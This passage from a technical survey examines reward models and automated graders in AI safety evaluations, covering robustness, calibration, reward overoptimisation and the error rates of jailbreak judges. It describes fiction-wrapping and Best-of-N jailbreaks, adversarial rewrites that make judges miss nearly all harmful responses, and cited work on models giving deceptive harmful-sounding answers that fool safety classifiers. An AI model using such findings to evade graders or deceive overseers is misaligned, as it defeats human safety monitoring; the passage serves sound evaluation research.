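The phrase does almost no harm when both responses contain it, so the scorer can still assess the rest of the text. But the phrase raises a response's score, and this can outweigh a real difference in quality. Kumar and colleagues found the bias with all seven base models they tried, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, and suggest that it comes from the training data. Adding modified examples to the data reduced the bias.

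They acknowledge that people don't usually write like this. The base models are also old, and a scorer that scores one response at a time may be affected differently. But a safety evaluation depends on the scorer ignoring harmless wording, and there is good reason to test for this when an added phrase can lower accuracy by 18 points on one dataset.

### A statistical test of robustness

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, offer a general method for deciding whether a change of this kind really degrades a scorer or the result is chance. It has four steps:

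1. For each labelled pair, compute the scorer's confidence in the preferred response, σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂).
2. Apply a change to every pair, such as adding typos to the prompts, and compute the confidence again.
3. Divide the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops. This is the effect size.
4. Reverse the sign of each drop at random, many times over, and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

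The last step works because confidence should be as likely to rise as to fall if the change has no systematic effect. If 4 out of 999 random versions match or exceed the real result, the *p*-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. Zang and colleagues tested ten changes on each model, so they also corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Five changes affect the prompt (emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typos). The other five affect the responses (synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting).

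They ran the test on 26 reward models, mostly scalar scorers, using the chat pairs in RM-Bench. They count 21 as failing, although their detailed results show a significant drop for 22. Translation significantly reduced confidence in all 22, synonyms in 20, and longer responses in only four. For the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, the leader on RewardBench 2, the effect size was 0.55 for translation, 0.45 for synonyms, 0.27 for typos and 0.26 for a random link. If the drops were normally distributed, an effect size of 0.55 would mean confidence fell in about 71% of pairs.

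A fall in confidence isn't necessarily an error, since a drop from 99% to 95% leaves the ranking unchanged. Zang and colleagues also say that synonyms and translation alter a response's meaning. If so, some loss of confidence would be appropriate.

The test can also miss a bias. As defined, the method applies each change to the responses to both members of a pair, so a general preference for a style such as Markdown largely cancels out. The Gemma-based Skywork scorer that gets 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs shows no significant drop under any of the ten changes. Its scores are stable but seem to depend heavily on style, so an evaluator would need to run both kinds of test.

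Reward models lost little confidence on maths and code but much more on chat and safety. Zang and colleagues think this is because judgments in those areas are more subjective, so superficial features have more influence.

They also checked whether a reward model's effect size on the test predicts the results of training with it. They chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones, and used each to train two copies of the same chat model with PPO, one on clean data and the other on data with typos, odd formatting and similar changes. GPT-5 then judged how the second copy compared with the first. The larger the reward model's effect size, the worse the second copy did, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The sample is small, and choosing models from the two extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would across all 26.

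### Calibration

Expected calibration error measures how far a scorer's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator groups predictions by confidence and computes

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a scorer makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6%. A scorer with a low error isn't necessarily useful. If it is right on 75% of pairs and has 75% confidence in every prediction, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which predictions are more reliable.

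WildReward has one of the lowest published errors for a scalar scorer. Peng and colleagues trained it on what users wrote next in real conversations. A language model sorted these messages by satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit praise. After discarding the unclear ones, the team had 186,000 examples across four levels, which they used to train Qwen3 models with an ordinal loss. The score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that satisfaction exceeds each of three cut-offs, so it estimates the average satisfaction level on a scale from 1 to 4.

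To measure calibration, they converted the score difference between two responses into a confidence with σ(*a* × difference + *b*). They fitted *a* and *b* on half of RM-Bench's normal-difficulty pairs. On the other half, WildReward's calibration error was 2.76% and ArmoRM's was 8.81%. These results depend on the fitting, which corrects consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. The same *a* and *b* might not work as well on other data.

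The score differences are calibrated, and they also help identify the pairs that the model grades more accurately. If an evaluator keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.2, about half remain, and accuracy on them is 87%, compared with 77% to 78% on all pairs. The other pairs could go to a person or a stronger model.

A calibrated confidence of 90% describes which of two answers people would choose. Both answers could be harmful, or neither, so calibration does not make a single score a probability of harm.

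Peng and colleagues did test single responses in a different way. On 948 held-out exchanges, they measured how well each scorer separated responses that satisfied users from ones that didn't, across all prompts. WildReward had a clearly higher AUROC than scorers trained on comparisons, as expected for a model trained on data that fix a common scale. The test also favoured WildReward because the test labels come from the same process as its training labels.

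User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for safety. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and the original labels counted those refusals as bad responses. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. On RM-Bench's harmful prompts, where the refusal should score higher, the 4-billion-parameter WildReward was right 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should score higher, it was right 72.0% of the time with the corrections and 97.0% without them. Some of this may be variation between training runs, because leaving out an unrelated set of labels also changed both accuracies. But the boundary between refusing and answering seems to depend on very few examples, and a low calibration error on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal that.

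*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes a different approach to calibration. Its reward model keeps the output head, so it is a verdict-token judge rather than a scalar scorer, but it learns from comparisons as scalar scorers do. It reads the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution over grades and trains on

P(A beats B) = sum over grades *k* of P(A gets *k*) × P(B gets less than *k*)

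If A has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while B has a 50% chance each of a 6 and a 5, then A beats B with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. B beats A with probability 0.2, and they tie with probability 0.2. Training on this formula pushes preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, regardless of their absolute quality. The method therefore labels some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" and pushes their grades into 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

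The paper measures calibration on these three levels of quality, using RewardBench responses. An untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a calibration error of 26.72%. Training on comparisons reduced it to 10.62%, and adding the quality labels reduced it to 5.18%. Calibration is closer to what a safety evaluation needs, because it concerns the level of a single response rather than the order of two. However, the levels describe general quality, not harm. An evaluator could train the same model with "harmful", "borderline" and "safe" labels, but would have to measure its calibration again. The paper also doesn't report a calibration error for a scalar scorer with the same backbone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from predicting a distribution.

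### Optimising against the score

A scorer that is accurate on ordinary responses can become unreliable when a system searches for high-scoring responses. Each score combines quality and error, so the search favours both better responses and errors that raise the score. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 points above the average, but its quality is only about 1.25 points above average. Quality falls only if errors grow faster than quality among the highest-scoring responses. An evaluator who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest harm score makes the same kind of selection, which is one source of false positives.

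*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the decline. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

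They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of the logarithm of its own probability for the response divided by the starting model's. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-N selection: *R* = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* (α − β log *d*)

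The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, it peaks at *d* = 2.7 (a KL divergence of about 7.4) and falls back to its starting value at *d* = 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55). Selecting the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so ordinary best-of-N selection applies fairly mild optimisation pressure.

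Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score for sizes they hadn't tested. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. A KL penalty like the one Stiennon and colleagues used raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so in this setting it was no better than stopping training early. These results depend on a gold model used in place of human judges. It has its own biases, and a proxy trained on its labels may share them in a way that wouldn't happen with human judgments.

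*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore isn't specific to scalar heads. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length bias can't be the only cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation.

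Malik and colleagues found that reward models of quite different accuracy trained equally good chat models with PPO. This need not conflict with the previous point, because they reported the best checkpoint from each run. If quality peaked and then declined, their figures would show only the peak, and a more accurate reward model might still have allowed longer training before the decline.

It is still unclear how long training can safely continue. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the rise and fall reported by Gao and colleagues as established and studies how it depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A proxy trained on few comparisons has larger errors, so the safe KL divergence should depend on how much preference data the developer has, as well as on the size of the reward model.

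## Scalar scorers and other judges in safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation that counts harmful responses, the evaluator sends the tested model harmful requests, often rewritten by a jailbreak attack. A grader reads each request and response and gives a grade, which a threshold turns into "harmful" or "safe". The evaluator then reports the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that led to a harmful response.

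Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, define an attack as the search for a prompt *P* that satisfies

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = true

Here *G* is the harmful goal and LLM(*P*) is the tested model's response. If an attack hides the lock-picking question inside a request for a short story, the judge gets the plain question and the story. The formula also defines success as the judge's verdict, so a harmless response that the judge wrongly flags counts as a successful attack.

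Some choices affect the reported attack success rate even if the grader makes no mistakes. JailbreakBench cuts responses off after 150 tokens by default, so its judge doesn't grade instructions that begin later. Many evaluations sample several responses to each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them. The choice of grader can matter as much. *When Scanners Lie*, a 2026 study of open-source testing tools, found that grading the same responses with a different grader can significantly change the rate.

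### How the common graders produce a grade

| Grader | Form of the grade | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | A number, with the safety border at zero | Scalar scorer |
| HarmBench classifier | "Yes" or "no" | Verdict-token judge |
| Llama Guard | "Safe" or "unsafe", then the type of harm | Verdict-token judge |
| ShieldGemma | Probability of "yes" | Verdict-token judge |
| WildGuard | Yes/no answers about the request and the response | Verdict-token judge |
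| Fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader | Expected grade from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1 | Verdict-token judge |
| Prompted chat model | A verdict, with or without written reasons | Verdict-token or generative judge |

The cost model is the only scalar scorer in the table. Dai and colleagues used such models for evaluation as well as training. They ran four chat models on the same prompts and plotted each response's reward and cost. This is convenient, but a chat model trained to get low costs from one cost model may also get undeservedly low costs from another trained on similar data. Dai and colleagues therefore also relied on human evaluations.

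An ordinary reward model is harder to reuse for this purpose because a score of zero has no fixed meaning and the model may give a high score to a helpful answer to a dangerous question.

The other graders keep their output heads, and most published audits test graders of this kind. There is little direct evidence about scalar heads, and it comes mainly from ranking tests and the cost models' agreement with safety labels.

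The cause of the errors determines how far an audit of verdict-token judges applies to scalar scorers. Both kinds grade a response by applying fixed weights to a hidden state. If a judge misses lock-picking instructions in a story because its training data contained no stories, a scalar head trained on the same data and backbone would probably miss them too.

Errors caused by the grading prompt or by random sampling don't carry over in this way. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B often refused to act as a judge, whereas a scalar scorer always outputs a number. But a scalar scorer can fail in ways a verdict-token judge can't, for example when the software loads a random head. To measure how much the head matters, researchers would have to train both kinds of grader on the same backbone and labels, then audit them on the same responses.

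### Errors in both directions

In 2024, Chao and colleagues compared six graders on 300 exchanges, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless ones that resembled harmful exchanges. Three experts labelled the jailbreak attempts and agreed about 95% of the time. Under the final labels, 110 of the 300 responses (37%) were harmful. The last column is calculated from these counts and the error rates.

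| Grader | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share graded harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based text matching | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |

These graders are now old, but they still show how much a result can depend on the grader, because the same responses would give a success rate anywhere from 20% to 74%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B for the benchmark, partly because its weights are public and it can't change without notice as GPT-4 could. They don't allow anyone who submits an attack to use that judge while developing the attack, since it could be tuned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

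Results from later checks differ on which kind of grader is better. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared graders' judgments with human labels on 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three prompted chat models had precision between 81% and 94% but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. In JailbreakBench, by contrast, the prompted models were the most accurate. One likely reason is that Gao's labels come from the HarmBench classifier's validation set, so they follow its developers' definition of harm. The two studies also used different prompts and chat models.

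Prompted judges can also err in the opposite direction, by flagging safe responses as harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio-input models, checks its judge against 500 human labels. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones. Its rate of harmful responses on this sample would therefore be 45%, compared with 37% from the human labels. The paper attributes the false positives to surface cues about the topic.

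The paper also argues that this bias makes the defence look less effective than it is, which is right if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence. A true fall from 40% to 10% would then appear as a fall from about 48% to 22%. But a defence changes how a model writes. If the model's refusals mention the dangerous topic less often, the judge may also produce fewer false positives, and part of the measured improvement would come from that drop in errors.

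The three automated graders used together in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had the opposite bias. Their verdicts matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. These figures imply that people marked about 41% of the sample as harmful and the graders about 33%.

The errors also varied by subject. The graders missed 33% of the harmful responses in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, and the false positive rate was highest for chemical threats, at 7.6%. A comparison of two models could therefore be wrong if one gives most of its harmful answers in biology and the other in cybersecurity. The human labels also have limits, because the labellers were experienced at attacking models but weren't experts in the subjects. The team rechecked all the cases where the graders and labellers disagreed, and only those,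 so the recheck could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

A grader's strictness may change from one version or dataset to the next. The original Llama Guard missed most of the harmful responses in JailbreakBench. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge had a much lower false positive rate there but agreed with people less often overall.

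### Changes of style

An evaluator might check a judge carefully on one set of responses and then use it on a model that writes differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how changing only the style of a response affects judges. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten responses again, and their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases.

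The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed and, for two of the styles, the share of safe responses it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Missed: original | Missed: bullet points | Missed: news | Missed: story | Wrongly flagged: original | Wrongly flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
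| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each of the 50 harmful responses counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 in the original style and 18 when they were written as stories, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which could be chance.

For three of the judges, the story style also reduced false positives, so part of the effect is a general shift towards "safe". A lower threshold for stories could undo that shift, but it couldn't undo the whole effect for the HarmBench classifier, whose overall accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. Llama Guard 3 shifted slightly towards "unsafe", so an evaluator can't correct for style without knowing how it affects the particular judge.

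Storytelling is a natural style for a response to a jailbreak, because many attacks wrap the request in fiction. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes a severe failure of this sort in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used as graders, all of which under-reported how often the tested model complied. On one set of responses they reported a compliance rate of 0.0%, while larger judges and people found substantial compliance. When the request was wrapped in fiction or put in the past tense, small models that answered with a single word tended to label the response as evasion.

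Overall agreement with people can hide this failure. In a validation set where 95% of the responses are refusals, a grader that labels every refusal correctly but never assigns the label "compliance" still agrees with people at least 95% of the time. The paper suggests counting the grader's labels, which requires no additional grading. If one label never appears in hundreds of grades, someone should read a few responses before publishing the rate.

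Style also affected judges' scores in other tests. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, built the *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool that checks whether a judge's score stays the same after edits that keep the meaning and changes after edits that alter it. In preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable throughout. Changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause failures.

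Eiras and colleagues also altered the responses to mislead the judges, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard's false negative rate rose from 2% to 100%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 90%, and Llama Guard 3's from 4% to 28%. The HarmBench classifier's rose from 12% to 24% in the main test and to 94% in a stronger version. WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on the unaltered responses, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses does not show how well it resists manipulation.

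Written reasoning didn't prevent the problem either. The share of harmful responses missed by Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter generative judge, rose from 6% to 90%, and it flagged 90% of the safe ones. The experiments didn't test scalar scorers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. If a tested model or an attack produces responses like these, a low attack success rate may only mean that the judge missed the harmful ones.

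### Responses that only sound harmful

Suppose a model answers the lock-picking question with confident instructions that could never open a lock. The model has complied with the request but given no real help. An evaluation that measures whether safety training holds should count this response as harmful, while one that measures danger to the public should not. Graders often count it as harmful in both cases, because it has the vocabulary and structure of a harmful answer.

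*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites two studies, by Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), which found that judges rely more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge, and that many supposed jailbreaks were made up or useless in practice. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who describe "strategic dishonesty", in which a model gives a deceptive answer that sounds harmful and fools safety classifiers. Such answers make the model seem more dangerous than it is and exaggerate the power of attacks that produce many of them.

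In *RASET* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 150 responses from three attacked models. The JailbreakBench judge and Llama Guard 4 had relatively high false positive rates, largely because they could count glitched or low-quality text as a successful attack. The rule that agreed best with the human labels required a response to violate the model's safeguards, form valid paragraphs and score at least 4 for quality. Requiring a score of 5 removed all the false positives but missed more harmful responses that were not as detailed as possible.

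A quality score helps catch gibberish but not necessarily fluent falsehoods, since a grader has to know the subject to recognise that a plausible procedure wouldn't work. If the people who label training data can't tell working instructions from fake ones, their "unsafe" labels record how dangerous a text looks, and a scalar head trained on those labels will learn to predict that.

### Accuracy on responses a judge has already flagged

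*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench and five methods, one of which sent the unchanged request many times. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5, producing 6,642 human labels.

Labellers rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A 3 meant the response gave some relevant information but with major caveats or gaps. The ratings measured compliance, not correctness, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response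 was harmful.

The paper gives contradictory figures for the result. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also notes that the number of responses falls as the rating rises. If so, only about one in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged was harmful according to the human labels.

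The researchers then tested four other graders, none of which has a scalar head: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, they used 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the graders' accuracies were close to that. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. How hard the responses were to grade depended on the combination of attack and model, so an evaluator couldn't use the same correction for an attack across all models.

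A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

These accuracy and AUROC figures are lower than the judges would get on all responses, because StrongREJECT had already removed nearly every plain refusal, and those are the easiest to judge. One automated grader had misjudged all the harmless responses that remained, and other graders are likely to make similar mistakes.

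For example, suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 1,000, half of which are harmful. A second judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 90% of the harmless ones among those 1,000, so its accuracy on them is 50%. The other 9,000 are all harmless, and it wrongly flags 1% of them. Overall, this judge is right about 94% of the time, but only 450 of the 990 responses it flags are harmful.

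A judge can therefore show high agreement in ordinary validation and near-chance accuracy in this audit. The audit still matters because an attack success rate depends on the flagged responses. It can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had judged safe.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a much better result from another check of hard cases. The researchers labelled 80 responses that their judge, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, had graded for harm, and they agreed with 91% of its verdicts. They chose prompts on which the judge had given different verdicts to two similar models, expecting these to be borderline. This check differed from the earlier one in its judge, its attacks and its selection of cases. The selection could include easy cases, because the verdicts also differ when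 one model refuses a request and the other answers it in full. On whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request, the researchers agreed with only 79% of the judge's verdicts.

### Agreement between judges

Evaluators often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging the judges' scores produced no clear correlation with the human ratings. The paper also measures agreement with a concordance score:

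concordance = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of judges that call the response harmful. The score is 1 if all four judges agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but still disagreed with people.

A majority vote works well when each judge is usually right and the judges' errors are independent. The researchers also released a set of 971 hard responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. If these came from the 2,746 balanced responses, they make up 35% of that sample. If four judges were each 57% accurate and made independent errors, at most one would be right on only about 22% of responses. The judges seem to share many mistakes, although one grader had already misjudged the sampled responses, which probably makes shared mistakes look more common than they are.

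The researchers propose a smaller benchmark, ReliableBench, of the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% on all the requests (or 53%, according to a figure caption). Some of this gain may disappear with new judges, because the researchers chose the requests using the original judges' accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same data. Even 70% is low for a balanced test. The benchmark also leaves out requests that are hard to judge, so it doesn't test judges on the harms those requests represent, which may include subtle ones such as propaganda.

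### Corrected success rates

False positives accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses to the same request. The Best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it could appear to succeed even against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

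The paper corrects for this by multiplying:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If an attack has a reported success rate of 95% and a precision of 20%, its corrected rate is 19%. An attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50% has a higher corrected rate, 30%. The paper shows a similar reversal in one comparison, where Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

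The reversal is good evidence that a ranking of attacks can depend on the judge's errors, but the corrected rates are rough estimates. Multiplying by precision removes false positives without adding back the harmful responses the judge missed, so it can make a model seem safer than it is. Precision is also calculated per response, while the success rate is calculated per request. If the judge flags several responses to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the precision.

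The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 20% and independent errors, the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful is 20% for one response, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a request that produces one misleading response will often produce more of the same kind, so ten flagged responses could all be false positives for the same reason. The most reliable way to use the extra responses is to have a person read some of them.

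In the audit, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level as each attack progressed, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks mainly break a model's tendency to refuse and don't make its answers more harmful. They acknowledge that the way they selected responses may contribute to this pattern, because keeping only flagged responses removes most of the early refusals and raises the starting level of harm.

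### Confidence and repeatability

Sending only the uncertain cases to a person works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several guard models, which are judges built to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. According to the summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they tended to be overconfident, and their calibration got worse on jailbreak attacks and on responses from different models. An evaluator who reviewed only verdicts with less than 90% confidence could therefore miss many errors, particularly on the attacks that the evaluation is about.

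Scalar scorers trained on yes/no labels are also likely to be overconfident, because the cross-entropy loss, like the Bradley–Terry loss, keeps decreasing as scores become more extreme on examples the scorer already gets right. A correction fitted on labelled responses may not hold if the attack or the tested model changes.

Some judges give different verdicts on the same response. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool doesn't set its grader's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its tokens, so the provider's default of 1.0 applies. The grader's verdicts on borderline responses changed between identical runs. If a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and samples its verdict, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. Tamba argues that a temperature of 0 is necessary but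 doesn't guarantee identical results.

A scalar scorer doesn't sample, so it gives the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. So does a verdict-token judge if the evaluator reads the token's probability instead of sampling a token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but *The Missing Compliance Class* stresses that reproducibility and validity are independent. For example, a grader that never detects compliance will report a compliance rate of 0.0% on every run.

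## From grader errors to a measured rate of harm

False positives raise an evaluation's reported rate of harm, and false negatives lower it. An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each error can calculate how far off the reported rate is and sometimes correct it.

### The error formula

Let *p* be the true share of harmful responses, FNR the grader's false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate. The grader flags a share 1 − FNR of the harmful responses and a share FPR of the safe ones, so

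observed rate = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR

Solving for *p* gives the inverse formula:

*p* = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe responses equally often. It is also the fraction of a change in the true rate that appears in the observed rate, so if *J* is 0.5 and the true rate rises by 10 percentage points, the observed rate rises by 5.

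The two kinds of error cancel only when *p* = FPR / (FPR + FNR). The observed rate is too high when *p* is below this value and too low when *p* is above it. A well-defended model rarely gives harmful responses, so its observed rate is usually too high.

### The MLCommons evaluator

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates that show how large the effect can be. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten by jailbreak attacks. The evaluator, a group of language-model judges, scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and on how much practical help it gives. It then returns a yes/no verdict rather than a scalar score. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response harmful.

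On human-labelled responses, the evaluator judged 16.4% of the harmful ones safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which gives a *J* of 0.457. If those error rates held everywhere, it would produce these results:

| True rate | Observed rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 40.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 47.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 60.8% | 69% |

A system that gives harmful responses 20% of the time would appear only slightly worse than one that gives them 5% of the time. For the second system, nine out of ten flagged responses would be safe.

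But these error rates can't hold on the benchmark's own responses. Maple and colleagues report that the eight models gave harmful responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attacked ones. Both rates are below 37.9%, the rate the evaluator would report if every response were safe. The inverse formula therefore gives harm rates of −59% and −42%, which are impossible. If the evaluator flags harmful responses at least as often as safe ones, its false positive rate on the attacked responses is at most 18.65%.

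The likely explanation is that the labelled sample was harder to grade than the benchmark. It contained 859 responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models. If it had fewer plain refusals than the benchmark, its false positive rate would be higher, because refusals are the easiest safe responses to recognise. The true rate of harm could therefore be above or below the reported one, and the published error rates aren't enough to determine which. In any evaluation, an observed rate below the measured false positive rate usually means that the labelled sample doesn't represent the graded responses.

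### Grading against a reference system

Maple and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark's rates as precise. They grade each system by dividing its rate by that of a fixed reference system, the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests. A ratio of up to 0.5 is graded "Very Good", 0.5 to 1.5 "Good", 1.5 to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less. Using a ratio is meant to cancel part of any error common to all systems, because that error also affects the reference.

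False negatives cancel when one system's measured rate is divided by another's. If the evaluator misses 16.4% of harmful responses and makes no other errors, true rates of 5% and 20% are measured as 4.2% and 16.7%, and the ratio is still 4. False positives don't cancel, because they add to both rates rather than scaling them. With the published error rates, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.17, and the worse system would move from "Poor" to "Good". Against a reference with a true rate of 5%, even a system that always gave harmful responses would have a ratio of only 2.1, so no system could be graded "Poor". A system that never gave harmful responses would have a ratio of 0.94 and couldn't reach "Very Good". The ratios must be distorted less than this in practice, since the real false positive rate is lower.

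A grader with the same error rates on every system preserves their order, but if the error rates differ between systems, the order can be wrong. Suppose two models both give harmful responses 10% of the time, and the grader misses 16.4% of these for each. One model refuses briefly, and the grader flags 5% of its safe responses. The other explains at length why the request is dangerous, and the grader flags 20% of its safe responses. Their observed rates are 12.9% and 26.4%, so the second model appears twice as harmful. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may vary with the length and format of responses and that their grading can't correct for this variation.

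Using the same grader for every system is therefore not enough to make their attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing these rates: the underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A shared grader that makes different errors on different systems fails the second condition. Similarly, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that the ranking of attacks can change if the grader's error rates depend on the attack.

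### Choosing a threshold for a scalar score

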